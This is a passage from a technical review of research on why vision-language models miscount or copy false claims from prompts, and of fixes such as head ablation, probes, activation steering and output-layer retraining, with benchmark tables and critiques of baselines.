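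Jiang and colleagues also tried removing the heads only when a probe detected a conflict between question and image. Accuracy on neutral questions stayed within 2 points in three models, but it fell from 73.5% to 68.8% in InternVL3 and from 63.4% to 56.9% in LLaVA-7B. In those two models, the larger reductions in hallucination came with a loss of accuracy that the hallucination rate alone does not measure.

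### From numbers to colours

Rudman and colleagues tested whether the heads chosen on counting transfer to colour. They applied those heads, unchanged, to prompts with a false colour, such as "Describe the purple banana" for a yellow one. The false colours were one, two or three steps from the true one on a colour wheel, so red became orange, yellow or green.

| Model | Repeats the false colour | Names the true colour | Names no colour |
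|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 99.0 → 4.8 | 1.0 → 79.2 | 0 → 16.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 79.7 → 20.3 | 20.3 → 70.1 | 0 → 9.6 |
| Janus-Pro | 85.2 → 44.6 | 14.8 → 45.1 | 0 → 10.3 |

The paper reports a reduction of 40% to 95%, which is close to the change in percentage points (41 to 94). The relative reductions are 48% for Janus-Pro, 75% for Qwen2-VL and 95% for LLaVA-OneVision. The heads clearly do more than handle numbers, since they also affect the results for purple bananas.

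The paper counts replies that name no colour as free of hallucination, although they wouldn't correct a user who believes the banana is purple. Naming the true colour is also weaker evidence that the model used the image than giving the true count is. The test uses unaltered images from Visual CounterFact, the dataset from *Pixels Versus Priors*, so the bananas are yellow, as the training data would predict. A model no longer influenced by the prompt could answer "yellow" from training alone. Repeating the test with a blue banana and a prompt that calls it purple would show whether the correct answers come from the image or from training, because only the image would support "blue".

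### Why POPE didn't move

Accuracy on POPE barely changed after the ablation, as Rudman and colleagues had expected. A POPE question asks whether there is a chair in the image and doesn't state that there is one. The ablated heads copy false statements from the prompt into the answer, so removing them should neither help nor hurt when the prompt contains no such statement. The result is reassuring about side effects, since the models still read the question and recognised the objects about as well as before, but POPE is unsuitable for testing whether the intervention reduces hallucination.

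Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, compared how well models deny that an absent object is present with how well they reject questions that assume it is. Their benchmark, HalluScope, pairs photographs with a plausible object that isn't there, such as a baseball cap at a baseball game. One question asks whether the image contains a cap, and another asks what logo appears on the cap. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the three models in the counting study, correctly denied the object 86.8% of the time when asked directly, but rejected the false assumption only 59.3% of the time. For the older LLaVA-1.5-7B, the figures were 54.6% and 6.3%.

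Khayatan and colleagues then fine-tuned both models to prefer answers that match the image. Fine-tuning isn't an activation intervention, but the results show that POPE can miss a large improvement. With the better of two versions of this training, Qwen2-VL's rate of rejecting false assumptions rose from 58.0% to 82.8%, while its POPE accuracy barely changed, from 86.9% to 87.2%.

The same model also rejected true assumptions more often. On CP-Bench, its accuracy rose from 19.2% to 75.0% when the object was absent but fell from 88.0% to 69.6% when it was present. If each answer amounts to accepting or rejecting the object, the formulas from the POPE section give a rise in d′ from about 0.3 to 1.2 and a shift in the criterion from −1.0 to +0.1. So the model got better at telling true assumptions from false ones, but part of its gain on absent objects came from a greater tendency to reject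 any assumption. An equivalent test for the counting heads would mix prompts that state right and wrong numbers and report the error rate for each.

A fix for copying can therefore work well without addressing most other sources of hallucination. If a model invents a vase in a caption because vases usually stand on coffee tables, the fix won't help. Answers from memory may depend on other heads. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports that ablating a small set of heads changed 68% to 96% of the colour answers that followed prior knowledge, across five models. Conversely, components chosen for their effect on POPE might not include the ones that copy a number.

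### The heads that two models share

LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL have different vision encoders but build on the same language model, Qwen2. They share five of their ten highest-ranked heads, including the top two, which are heads 3 and 6 in the first layer. Two random sets of ten, drawn from hundreds of heads, would usually have none in common. All three heads ablated in Qwen2-VL are also among the ten ablated in LLaVA-OneVision.

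Rudman and colleagues conclude that the copying comes mainly from the language model and that training on images did not remove it. The overlap supports this, as do the false-premise heads in text-only models. But the overlap was found in only one pair of models, and Rudman and colleagues don't report applying one model's heads to the other or testing Qwen2 without images. The third model, Janus-Pro, uses a different language model, so its head numbers can't be compared with those of the other two. Its strongest head is also in the first layer, however.

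Findings about particular heads don't always carry over to other models. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* repeated an earlier text-only experiment on heads that influence whether a model answers with a known fact or a false statement from the prompt. The original results held for GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B, but in Llama 3.1 8B the heads were much less specialised. The effect also weakened when the prompt didn't repeat the false statement word for word. Rudman and colleagues' misleading counting prompts all follow one template with the number written as a digit, so it isn't known whether the same heads matter when a user writes "I can see four waterlilies, what colour are they?"

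The two vision studies also found the important heads in different layers. In the counting study, seven of LLaVA-OneVision's top ten heads and five of Qwen2-VL's are in the first layer, before the language model has done much to combine image and text. Jiang and colleagues found them in the middle and later layers. Both results could be right if early heads attach the number to the noun and later heads carry the result to the answer, but neither study tested this in a single model.

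The early heads may not copy anything themselves. The ranking shows only that the false number tends to disappear when a head is removed. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) makes the same distinction for text-only models. Patching identifies heads that carry the user's opinion, whereas ablation is better suited to testing whether an edit is useful, because it also removes whatever else a head does.

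The attention patterns are also inconclusive. The top head in LLaVA-OneVision attends mostly to nearby text, the one in Janus-Pro mostly to image tokens, and the one in Qwen2-VL to both. None has a clear peak at the number. The ablated models may treat "the 4 cats" as little more than "the cats". That would explain the results for counts and colours and the unchanged POPE scores, but such a model might have trouble with "describe the red car" when the image shows a street full of cars.

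The misleading prompts always wrote the number as a digit, and before the ablation nearly every reply with a digit was wrong. Janus-Pro used a digit in 44.0% of its replies that contained a number. After the ablation, the share was under 5% in all three models. But even before the ablation, most of LLaVA-OneVision's wrong replies spelled the number out, turning "4" into "four", so they can't be simple repetition of a token. The evidence on copying conflicts for Qwen2-VL. After the ablation, it used fewer digits in reply to misleading count prompts, but it kept the prompt's wording more often in the colour test, in 54.0% of replies instead of 40.2%.

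The ablated models also attended more to the image. At the layer with the largest change, the image's share of attention rose by 12.1 percentage points in LLaVA-OneVision, 5.3 in Qwen2-VL and 3.7 in Janus-Pro. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) found that attention to a video fell when the question contained a false claim. In instruction-tuned models, the video's share of attention hardly changed in the first six layers but was about 15 points lower by layer 27. On average, the drop was roughly three times as large as in the same kind of model before instruction tuning, which suggests that instruction tuning also makes models follow false claims in the prompt. These results are correlations, as the video study notes, and a model that attends more to the image doesn't necessarily take the count from it.

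## Correct counts inside models that answer wrongly

Even without their copying heads, the three models that Rudman and colleagues tested still gave the wrong count for about a fifth of the photographs. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) argue that a model that miscounts has often worked out the right count internally but answers with a different one. They looked for the right count in the activations of four open models (InternVL2-1B, InternVL2-4B, Qwen3-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-8B), tried to push wrong answers towards it, and built a method for asking the question again when a mistake seems likely.

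### Three probes on the same activation

El-Shangiti and colleagues made four sets of 1,170 images, each showing one to nine non-overlapping circles, squares or triangles on a white background. The sets differ in whether the objects in an image share a colour and whether they share a shape. Each count from one to nine appears equally often. The team trained probes on 80% of each set and tested them on the remaining 234 images. For photographs, they took the CountBench images with at most nine objects and split them in half.

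Each probe takes as input the activation x at the last token of the prompt, in one layer. The truth probe predicts y, the number of objects in the image. The answer probe predicts ŷ, the number the model is about to give, and the error probe predicts only whether ŷ and y differ. The team tried several designs. In the logistic design, every number c from 1 to 9 has its own direction w(c), and the probe picks the number with the largest w(c)·x. The circular design converts x into an angle, with the numbers arranged like hours on a clock, and the most flexible design is a small neural network. Some error probes compare a truth probe with an answer probe and flag the image when their predictions differ.

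All the truth probe designs exceeded an F1 of 80%, except one that computes a single number and rounds it. Because the nine counts were equally common, an F1 of 80% is close to 80% accuracy. InternVL2-1B answered only 24% to 30% of the synthetic questions correctly. If its truth probe was right 80% of the time, the probe found the right number and the model gave a wrong one for at least half of the images. The truth probes also reached their best scores in earlier layers than the answer probes, which peaked near the end. El-Shangiti and colleagues take this to mean that a model encodes the correct count well before it selects an answer.

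The gap is much smaller in the stronger models. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 92% of the questions in one set correctly, so a near-perfect truth probe adds little information beyond the model's own answers on that set.

### What a successful probe shows

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may pick up a pattern that the model never uses as a count. The drawn objects have a fixed size on a white background, so the coloured area grows with their number, and a probe could do well by using the area alone. El-Shangiti and colleagues say that their findings also hold on CountBench, whose photographs don't offer this shortcut. The logistic and circular probes also did about as well as the neural network, which is some evidence that the probes weren't computing the count themselves, since simple probes are less able to do so. But even a perfectly accurate truth probe wouldn't show that the model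 uses the count.

A low probe score also doesn't necessarily mean that the count is missing from the model's activations. The answer probe for InternVL2-1B stayed at an F1 of about 60% to 65%, although the activations from which the model computes its answer must contain that answer in some form.

The error probes for the same model did much better, with an F1 above 90%. However, InternVL2-1B is wrong on 70% to 76% of the synthetic images, so a detector that flags every answer would already have an F1 of 82% to 87%, if F1 is calculated for the errors. El-Shangiti and colleagues raise another doubt about the error probes they trained on the vision encoder. Models make more mistakes on images with many objects, so a probe can score well by recognising crowded images, without any information about the mistake itself. The language model's activations also encode the number of objects, so error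 probes trained on them could use the same shortcut. It would be useful to compare the probes with a detector given only the number of objects.

The paper's title refers to a comparison of the truth and answer probes using SVCCA, which compares the sets of directions along which two probes read an activation. The score is 1 if the sets are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. If each probe uses a single direction, the score is the absolute cosine of the angle between the two directions. The circular and neural-network probes scored close to 0, and the linear probes scored higher but well below 1. El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that the true count and the model's answer occupy misaligned parts of the activation.

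This evidence is weak because two probes can read the same information along different directions. For example, if two entries of an activation both equal the number of objects, five objects give (5, 5). A probe reading along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1) are both always right, yet their score is 0. The near-zero averages also include Qwen3-VL-8B, whose answers matched the true count on 67% to 92% of the synthetic images. Its truth and answer probes were learning mostly the same labels, so a conflict between truth and answer can't be the main reason for a low score. The paper does not report a baseline for two probes trained on identical labels from different random starts, which would show how low the score falls without any conflict.

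### Pushing the answer towards the true number

Steering gives more direct evidence of whether the model uses these directions. El-Shangiti and colleagues first let InternVL2-1B answer each test question. They then ran it again and changed the activation in the layer where the logistic truth probe had worked best:

v = (w(y) − w(ŷ)) / ‖w(y) − w(ŷ)‖

new x = x + α · (‖x‖ / √D) · v

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x, D is its number of entries, and α sets the strength of the change. If the image shows five objects and the model answered "four", v points away from the probe's direction for 4 and towards its direction for 5. The factor ‖x‖/√D keeps the length of the added vector proportional to that of x. The team tried values of α from 5 to 65, which change x by a large amount. If x had 900 entries, for example, α = 30 would add a vector as long as x itself.

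Accuracy rose from about 27% to a peak near 46% on the set with mixed colours and mixed shapes, and by about 6 to 8 points on the two sets in which all the objects in an image have the same shape. Random directions of the same length left accuracy near its starting value at low strengths and lowered it as the strength grew, so the gains did not come from disturbing the network in general. Pushing too strongly in the probe's direction also lowered accuracy, which fell below its starting value at around α = 45 on the set with one colour and mixed shapes.

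Calculating the direction v requires knowing the true count, so the experiment can't be used as a fix for wrong answers. It does show that the directions found by the probe causally influence the number the model gives.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the direction, because the method also uses the knowledge that an answer is wrong. Replacing every wrong answer with a random other number from 1 to 9 would make one in eight of them right, raising accuracy from 27% to 36%. The peak of 46% is well above that, but gains of 6 to 8 points are not clearly more than random replacement would add. A stricter control would steer towards a number that is neither the model's answer nor the true count, and check whether the model then gives that number. The formula also leaves v undefined when the first answer is already correct. The team must have steered those answers in some way that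 the paper doesn't explain, because accuracy could not otherwise have fallen below its starting value. The peaks are calibration results, because the team used the same images to choose the best strength and to measure how well it works.

### The count that a model can read itself

Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, decoded counts from activations without training a probe. Their tool, CountScope, takes the activation of part of an image, inserts it in place of a placeholder object in a very simple counting question, and records the model's answer. Because the model's own later layers decode the count, the result can't come from a probe that has learned to count. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-VL-7B and drawn images of one to nine shapes.

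In a picture of five identical shapes, the first three objects were mostly read as 1, 2 and 3, with probabilities of 0.51, 0.63 and 0.71. The fourth was read as 5 (0.49) more often than as 4 (0.34), and the fifth as 5 (0.76). The model seems to keep a running count as it moves through the picture. This count is less exact than in a written list of repeated words, where the same test gave the right position with a probability of at least 0.84 up to nine items. Background patches also carry the count, and in the larger images they gave the right total more often (0.61) than the objects did (0.42). An intervention that changes only the tokens covering the objects may therefore leave much of the count unchanged.

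Hasani and colleagues then copied the activations for the last k objects of one picture over those for the first k objects of another. If the first picture has five objects, the second has four and k = 1, a model that recounts everything should answer 4, while one that continues a running count from 5 should answer 5 + 4 − 1 = 8. The answers moved clearly but only partly towards the continued count. Such shifts are measured by averaging the rise in probability of the predicted answer and the fall in probability of the original one, so 1 would be a complete switch. Here the shift was between 0.22 and 0.51.

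Hasani and colleagues also steered the count by subtracting the average activation of objects in position i from that of objects in position j, and adding the difference to an object in layers 21 to 26. The effect was 0.47 for a shift of one, 0.62 for two, 0.33 for three and 0.25 for four. They report that this also works with differences taken from another counting task, such as counting animals. This is a modest test of transfer, and El-Shangiti and colleagues' directions have not had a test of this kind. The difference vector doesn't depend on the image's true count, but someone still has to decide how far to shift each answer, so this isn't a usable fix either.

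When a picture contained several kinds of shape, the model's representation of each object encoded the count of its own kind more strongly than the total. In written lists, the count for a kind restarted from one after a long enough run of other items. A similar restart in images might partly explain why models struggle with mixed shapes, since a model that restarts its count of triangles after a group of circles will report too few.

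Both studies mostly cover pictures of up to nine objects, and a correct count may be harder to find in pictures with more. Hasani and colleagues found that larger numbers appear only in deeper layers, and that the signal in images weakened beyond five objects. When they drew lines dividing pictures of 10 to 20 objects into four regions, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 50.4%, compared with 15.3% for step-by-step reasoning without the lines. The average probability that the last three regions carried their own correct count also rose, from 0.18 to 0.37. If the models had already held the right totals and only misreported them, changing the picture shouldn't have helped this much.

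*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, by contrast, reports that linear probes on the visual part of a model could still separate quantities of stones on drawn Go boards well beyond the range on which the model had been trained. But a probe can do this from how much of the board the stones cover, so the result doesn't show that the model counted them.

### Asking again when a probe predicts an error

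El-Shangiti and colleagues' usable method changes the prompt rather than the activations. An error probe estimates the chance of a mistake from the activation at the end of the question. If the estimate is 50% or more, the model gets the question again with its first answer and the words "That's definitely wrong. The correct count should be:". Otherwise the first answer stands. This step doesn't require the true count, although training the probe requires images with known counts.

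Accuracy, averaged over four kinds of error probe, rose in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. The largest gain was 15.6 points, for InternVL2-4B, whose accuracy on the set with mixed colours and shapes rose from 34.6% to 50.2%. The paper gives an average gain of 5.3 points, which matches the average for the 16 combinations with drawn images. The average for all 20, including CountBench, is 5.6 points.

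The team compared this with asking every question again, and with asking again on the same number of randomly chosen questions. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The rows for drawn shapes are averages over the four sets.

| Model and images | First answer | Random re-asking | Always re-asking | Probe decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B, shapes | 26.0 | 26.2 | 26.6 | 33.3 |
| InternVL2-4B, shapes | 39.3 | 44.7 | 46.8 | 47.5 |
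| Qwen3-VL-2B, shapes | 68.7 | 69.0 | 69.4 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, shapes | 82.3 | 83.9 | 87.1 | 87.1 |
| InternVL2-1B, CountBench | 40.2 | 46.8 | 49.2 | 47.0 |
| InternVL2-4B, CountBench | 51.3 | 51.7 | 54.7 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, CountBench | 72.9 | 73.7 | 78.8 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, CountBench | 79.9 | 81.1 | 89.0 | 88.6 |

Always re-asking scored higher than the probe-triggered method in 7 of the 20 combinations and tied in one. Nearly all of the probe's advantage comes from InternVL2-1B on drawn shapes. In the other 16 combinations, the two methods differ by about 0.1 points on average, and on CountBench always re-asking was slightly better overall. The probe-triggered method's largest gain was 15.6 points, but the probe contributed little to it, because always re-asking gained 16.2 points in the same combination and random re-asking gained 11.1.

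The probe can save computing time. For Qwen3-VL-8B on CountBench, re-asking every question gained 9.1 points, and re-asking only the questions the probe flagged gained 8.7. Re-asking the same number of questions chosen at random gained 1.2 points, which suggests that the probe flagged perhaps one question in seven. El-Shangiti and colleagues say that the method in general re-asks only a small subset. This can't be true of the weaker models, since a good detector has to flag most answers from a model that is usually wrong.

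The second answers provide little evidence that the models use a correct count they already hold. Replacing a wrong answer with a different number at random would be right 12.5% of the time. When the probe correctly flagged an error by InternVL2-1B, re-asking fixed it in 8% to 11% of cases on three of the drawn sets and in about 16% on the fourth. This model's gain therefore comes mainly from using the probe to avoid re-asking when the answer is already correct, since always re-asking changes many correct answers too. Qwen3-VL-8B fixed 25% to 61% of its flagged errors, which is much better than guessing, but it made few errors to begin with.

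For InternVL2-1B, the truth probe would count far more accurately than the model, with or without a second question. If the probe's F1 of over 80% means a similar accuracy, its counts would be right much more often than the 33.3% in the table. Reporting the probe's count directly would turn the system into a specialised counter for drawn shapes, much as adding an object detector did in GroundCount.

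The paper's rank correlation of 0.80 between an error probe's F1 and the gain in accuracy is also weaker evidence for the probes than it seems, because a model that makes many mistakes has more to correct and its errors are easier to flag with a high F1. The comparison with entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's answer probabilities are, is better evidence. Using entropy to choose the questions for InternVL2-1B lowered accuracy on two of the four drawn sets, while using the error probe raised it on all four. These runs used a different second prompt, in which the model appears to admit a mistake and promises to recount step by step. This prompt raised the gain on one set to about 16 points but did worse than the standard prompt on another.

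*Counting Circuits* identifies four groups of attention heads as essential for counting. One group detects difficulty or whether an object exists, and the other three locate the objects, pass information from image to text and combine it into a count. If El-Shangiti and colleagues' models have similar heads, their error probes may partly be picking up the first group's signal of how hard the picture is.

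The team tested each probe on held-out images from the dataset it was trained on, and repeated the whole procedure with new probes for CountBench. They did not test a probe trained on drawn circles on photographs without retraining it, and they list transfer to real-world settings as unverified. They tested only two model families and steered only one model.

### Changing attention instead

If a model loses the count because it doesn't attend enough to the image, a fixed change to its attention might partly recover it. In *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025) tried 18 such changes on pictures with up to 50 objects on patterned backgrounds. These changes work like the re-weighting in CounterCount, except that a segmentation model finds the objects automatically, instead of people drawing boxes by hand.

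Doubling the attention to all visual tokens in every layer lowered exact-match accuracy from 33% to 7% in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 32% to 16% in Kimi-VL-A3B. Halving it also lowered accuracy. The change that helped Qwen most consistently applied only to the late layers, where it doubled attention to the objects and halved attention to the background. It raised accuracy from 33% to 35% on the drawn pictures and from 22% to 26% on photographs from FSC-147. The FSC-147 accuracies are consistent with a test set of about 50 photographs, so the second gain amounts to two more correct answers. All 18 changes lowered Kimi's accuracy on the drawn pictures, and the one that helped Qwen lowered Kimi's accuracy on the photographs from 16% to 14%.

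The results for Kimi don't support Sengupta and colleagues' claim that the changes guided by object masks are robust and generalizable. With 18 changes to choose from, some would probably look good on 50 photographs by luck. Hasani and colleagues found, in a different model, that the background holds much of the information about the count, which may also help explain why directing attention to the objects improves counting so little.

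### Retraining the output layer

Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025) traced the problem to the output layer in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*. They drew one to nine identical objects on a 9×9 grid, using 24 combinations of shape and colour, and trained linear probes to predict the count from the activations of five VLMs. Probes on the final token's last-layer activation were almost always right. The output layer, which converts that same activation into scores for the vocabulary, was about 30 percentage points less accurate than the probes in LLaVA-OneVision, and the other models showed a similar pattern.

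The team therefore retrained only the output layer. Unlike steering towards the true number, this can be used on a new image, though it isn't an activation intervention. Average accuracy on the drawn images rose by 17.1 points, from 61.0% to 78.1%, which means 44% fewer errors. InternVL3 gained the most, 21.2 points. The training images had the same style as the test images but showed different objects (white shapes and coloured plus signs) in different positions, so this was a harder test than the one El-Shangiti and colleagues gave their probes.

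An output layer is also a linear readout of the activation, so in principle it could have matched the near-perfect probes. It may have fallen short partly because the probes had an easier task. They were trained and tested on the same 24 kinds of object, and every arrangement of positions appears 24 times, once for each kind. Unless all copies of an arrangement were on the same side of the train-test split, a probe could do well by recognising arrangements it had already seen. The retrained layer had to handle new objects and positions, so its 78% may be a better estimate of how well a linear readout of the count generalises.

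Alghisi and colleagues also retrained the output layer on 3,000 photographs from PixMo-Count and tested it on 480 others. Average accuracy rose 4.5 points, from 57.8% to 62.2%, cutting errors by about 11%. All five models improved, by 3.0 to 7.6 points. Because they trained this layer on photographs, the result doesn't show whether a layer retrained on drawn shapes helps with photographs. The smaller gain suggests that the output layer misreads a correct count in a smaller share of the errors on photographs, where objects overlap and vary in appearance, than on a clean grid.

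## Steering vectors built against object hallucination, and their effect on count scores

El-Shangiti and colleagues' steering needed the true count of every image, so it could not work on a new photograph whose count was unknown. A fixed steering vector does not need the count, because researchers compute it once from examples and then add it for every image and question. Most fixed vectors for VLMs are designed to stop a model from naming absent objects. They might improve counting too if they work by making the model rely more on the image. Published count scores on MME do rise with these vectors, by 5 to 36 points out of 200.

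### Computing a direction from good and bad runs

The usual method compares pairs of runs that differ in one respect. In the good run, the model might process a photograph with an accurate caption, and in the bad run the same photograph with a caption that adds an invented object. The researcher records the activation at the same layer and token position in both runs and subtracts the bad one from the good one. Whatever the runs share, such as the photograph, mostly cancels out. Here are three invented pairs, with activations of two entries:

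| Photograph | Good run | Bad run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, −2) |
| 2 | (4, 2) | (2, 4) | (2, −2) |
| 3 | (3, 3) | (3, 5) | (0, −2) |
| Average | (3, 2) | (2, 4) | (1, −2) |

The steering vector is v = (1, −2), the difference between the two averages. Suppose a new question produces the activation (2, 3), which is closer to the bad average than to the good one. Adding 0.5·v gives (2.5, 2), which is much closer to the good average.

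Some methods replace the average with the first principal direction of the differences, which is the direction of the line that best fits them. For these three pairs it is (0.50, −0.87), close to the average difference scaled to length one, (0.45, −0.89). However, principal component analysis (PCA), the standard way to find this direction, usually subtracts the average first. Doing so here gives (1, 0), which describes how the pairs differ from each other rather than how good runs differ from bad ones.

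Any other consistent difference between the runs also ends up in v. If the accurate captions are longer, for example, adding v may make the model write more.

### VTI: one direction for the image and one for the text

Liu and colleagues call their method Visual and Textual Intervention (VTI). They had noticed that small disturbances to an image, such as added noise, strongly change about 15% of the vision encoder's features. Averaging the features over many disturbed copies of the image reduced the number of invented objects in captions, while disturbing the image without averaging increased it.

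Running the encoder dozens of times for every question would be slow, so VTI estimates in advance how averaging changes the activations. For each calibration image, the team made 50 copies with random parts masked, averaged the encoder's activations over the copies and subtracted the activations for the intact image. The first principal direction of these differences is the visual direction. The team set the mask ratio to 0.99, and if this means that each mask hid 99% of the image, the masking was much stronger than the mild disturbances that motivated the method.

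For the textual direction, the team paired accurate captions with altered versions. GPT-3.5 listed objects that often appear alongside those in a caption, and LLaVA-1.5 wrote a new caption that included one of these and one object from a list of uncertain ones. The team ran the model on the image with each caption, subtracted one set of last-token activations from the other, and again took the first principal direction. In the published example, the altered caption adds a water bottle, but it is also shorter and describes what one man is doing as uncertain. The direction may therefore represent length and tone as well as invented objects.

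At test time, VTI adds both directions at every layer and every token position:

vision encoder: h + α · d(vision)

language model: h + β · d(text)

The paper gives the number of calibration examples as 50 in some places and 80 in others. The team used the same directions across benchmarks but changed the strengths, setting both to 0.4 for captions and 0.9 for MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open questions in eight categories. On MMHal-Bench, principal directions lowered LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate from 61.5% to 51.0%, while plain averages lowered it to 58.0%.

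One of the eight categories is counting, which has 12 questions. GPT-4 rates each answer from 0 to 6, and a rating below 3 means the answer contains a hallucination. VTI raised LLaVA-1.5's average on the counting questions from 1.67 to 2.42, a total gain of nine rating points across the 12 answers. VCD and OPERA, which change how the model chooses its words instead of steering its activations, also scored 2.42.

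### What four later methods changed

Su, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering Decoding*, had the model describe 1,000 photographs from COCO's training set. They marked every token in a sentence as hallucinated if the sentence mentioned an object missing from the photograph's COCO labels. Their vector is the average activation of the unmarked tokens minus that of the marked ones. Marking whole sentences puts many correct words in the hallucinated group. Hallucinations also become more common later in a caption, so the vector may partly represent a token's position.

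Their method, ASD, runs the model twice, once with a push along the vector and once with a push against it. It then combines the scores that the two runs give each possible next token:

final score = (1 + α) × score with the push along v − α × score with the push against v

For example, the push along v might give "yes" a score of 1.0 and "no" 1.2, while the push against v gives "yes" 1.6 and "no" 0.8. With α = 1, the final scores are 2 × 1.0 − 1.6 = 0.4 for "yes" and 2 × 1.2 − 0.8 = 1.6 for "no". The lead of "no" grows from 0.2 to 1.2 without a stronger push, which is useful because strong pushes distort the activations. On POPE's COCO questions, pushing in one direction alone raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by at most 1.8 points, and the two-way contrast raised it by 2.9.

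ICT (Image-Object Cross-Level Trusted Intervention) steers selected attention heads instead of whole activations. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave the model the question "What is it in the image?" followed by the name of an object in the photograph. They compared each head's output on the clear photograph with its output when noise blurred either the whole photograph or just the object. For each head, they trained a probe to tell the clear outputs from the blurred ones. They then added the average difference between the two only to the heads whose probes were most accurate. Heads sensitive to the whole image were mostly in early layers, such as 4 and 10 of 32, while heads sensitive to the object were mostly in later layers, such as 20 and 22.

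Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* that one vector can't suit every question. Their method, DMAS, sorts calibration questions into four clusters by meaning and computes a vector for each cluster from runs with right and wrong answers. For a new question, it uses the vector of the cluster whose questions are closest in meaning. It adds a second vector, the same for all questions, computed from clear and noisy images. DMAS steers the heads with the largest differences between good and bad runs, and these are concentrated in layers 30 and 31. ICT's probes mostly selected much earlier layers. The size of the difference may be a poor guide to a head's relevance if activations are generally larger near the end of the network.

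VTI steers every token of the answer as the model writes it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Prefill-Time Intervention for Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* that this is too late, because one invented object can lead to others. Before writing anything, a VLM processes the image and question and stores two vectors, a key and a value, per token for each attention head. The key determines how strongly later tokens attend to that token, and the value is the information they copy from it. Their method, PTI, changes these stored vectors once, before the first word of the answer. For the image, it uses the difference between a photograph showing only the labelled object and one showing only the background. For the text, it uses the difference between a caption's object words and its other words.

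The table summarises the calibration data and the settings that each team tuned.

| Method | Calibration data | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| VTI | 50 or 80 COCO images with paired captions | Two strengths, ten values each |
| ASD | Model's captions of 1,000 COCO images | Two strengths, six values each; best for LLaVA-1.5 were 0.2 and 0.4 |
| ICT | 1,500 POPE questions about COCO images | One strength and the number of heads, 16 combinations |
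| DMAS | Questions from AMBER and SEED-Bench | Two strengths and the number of heads, up to 726 combinations |
| PTI | 100 COCO images with questions | One strength for keys and one for values |

### The gains on POPE depend on the baseline

The next table gives accuracy on POPE's COCO questions, averaged over the random, popular and adversarial sets, and scores on MME's existence and count subtasks. Liu and colleagues did not report MME scores for VTI, so those come from a re-run by Zhang and colleagues. The MME scores for ICT come from Yin and colleagues.

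| Method | Model | POPE accuracy (%) | MME existence | MME count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTI, original | LLaVA-1.5 | 79.8 → 86.5 | – | – |
| VTI, original | Qwen-VL | 83.5 → 85.2 | – | – |
| VTI, re-run | LLaVA-1.5 | 79.9 → 80.4 | 180.0 → 185.0 | 143.3 → 153.3 |
| VTI, re-run | Qwen-VL-Chat | 83.7 → 83.3 | 180.0 → 185.0 | 115.0 → 145.0 |
| VTI, re-run | DeepSeek-VL-Chat | 83.9 → 84.8 | 190.0 → 195.0 | 153.3 → 158.3 |
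| ASD | LLaVA-1.5 | 85.1 → 88.0 | – | – |
| ASD | Qwen-VL-Chat | 86.4 → 88.1 | – | – |
| ICT | LLaVA-1.5 | 81.4 → 87.4 | 175.7 → 190.0 | 124.7 → 160.4 |
| ICT | Qwen-VL | 83.6 → 87.5 | 155.0 → 180.0 | 127.7 → 145.0 |
| DMAS | LLaVA-1.5 | 81.4 → 86.8 | 175.7 → 195.0 | 124.7 → 158.3 |
| DMAS | Qwen-VL | 83.7 → 87.6 | 155.0 → 170.0 | 127.7 → 145.0 |
| PTI | LLaVA-1.5 | 79.9 → 82.2 | 180.0 → 195.0 | 143.3 → 163.3 |
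| PTI | Qwen-VL-Chat | 83.7 → 85.7 | 180.0 → 185.0 | 115.0 → 140.0 |
| PTI | DeepSeek-VL-Chat | 83.9 → 85.1 | 190.0 → 195.0 | 153.3 → 163.3 |

VTI's gain of 6.7 points on LLaVA-1.5 shrank to half a point in the re-run. One likely reason is how the model picks its answer. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable answer, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. With sampling, a model that gives "no" a probability of 0.6 still answers "yes" 40% of the time. Su and colleagues measured LLaVA-1.5 without any steering and got 81.5% with sampling and 85.1% with greedy decoding. That 3.6-point increase is larger than the 2.9 points that ASD then added.

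Several of the other gains seem to include this switch. In ICT's POPE results, the unmodified model samples its answers, but according to the paper's supplement, the team used greedy decoding in its experiments. DMAS also runs at temperature 0, which amounts to greedy decoding, and its table has the same LLaVA-1.5 baseline as ICT's. Measured against Su and colleagues' greedy baseline, ICT's gain falls from 6.0 points to about 2.2 and DMAS's from 5.4 to about 1.7. These figures are rough because prompts and software differ between teams. Liu and colleagues describe their baseline as beam search, another method without random draws, but its 79.8% is almost the same as the 79.9% Zhang and colleagues got with sampling. Yin, Si and Wang had found a similar side effect in contrastive decoding.

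VTI's effect on captions held up much better in the re-run. With greedy decoding used both without and with VTI, the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 47.4% to 35.4%.

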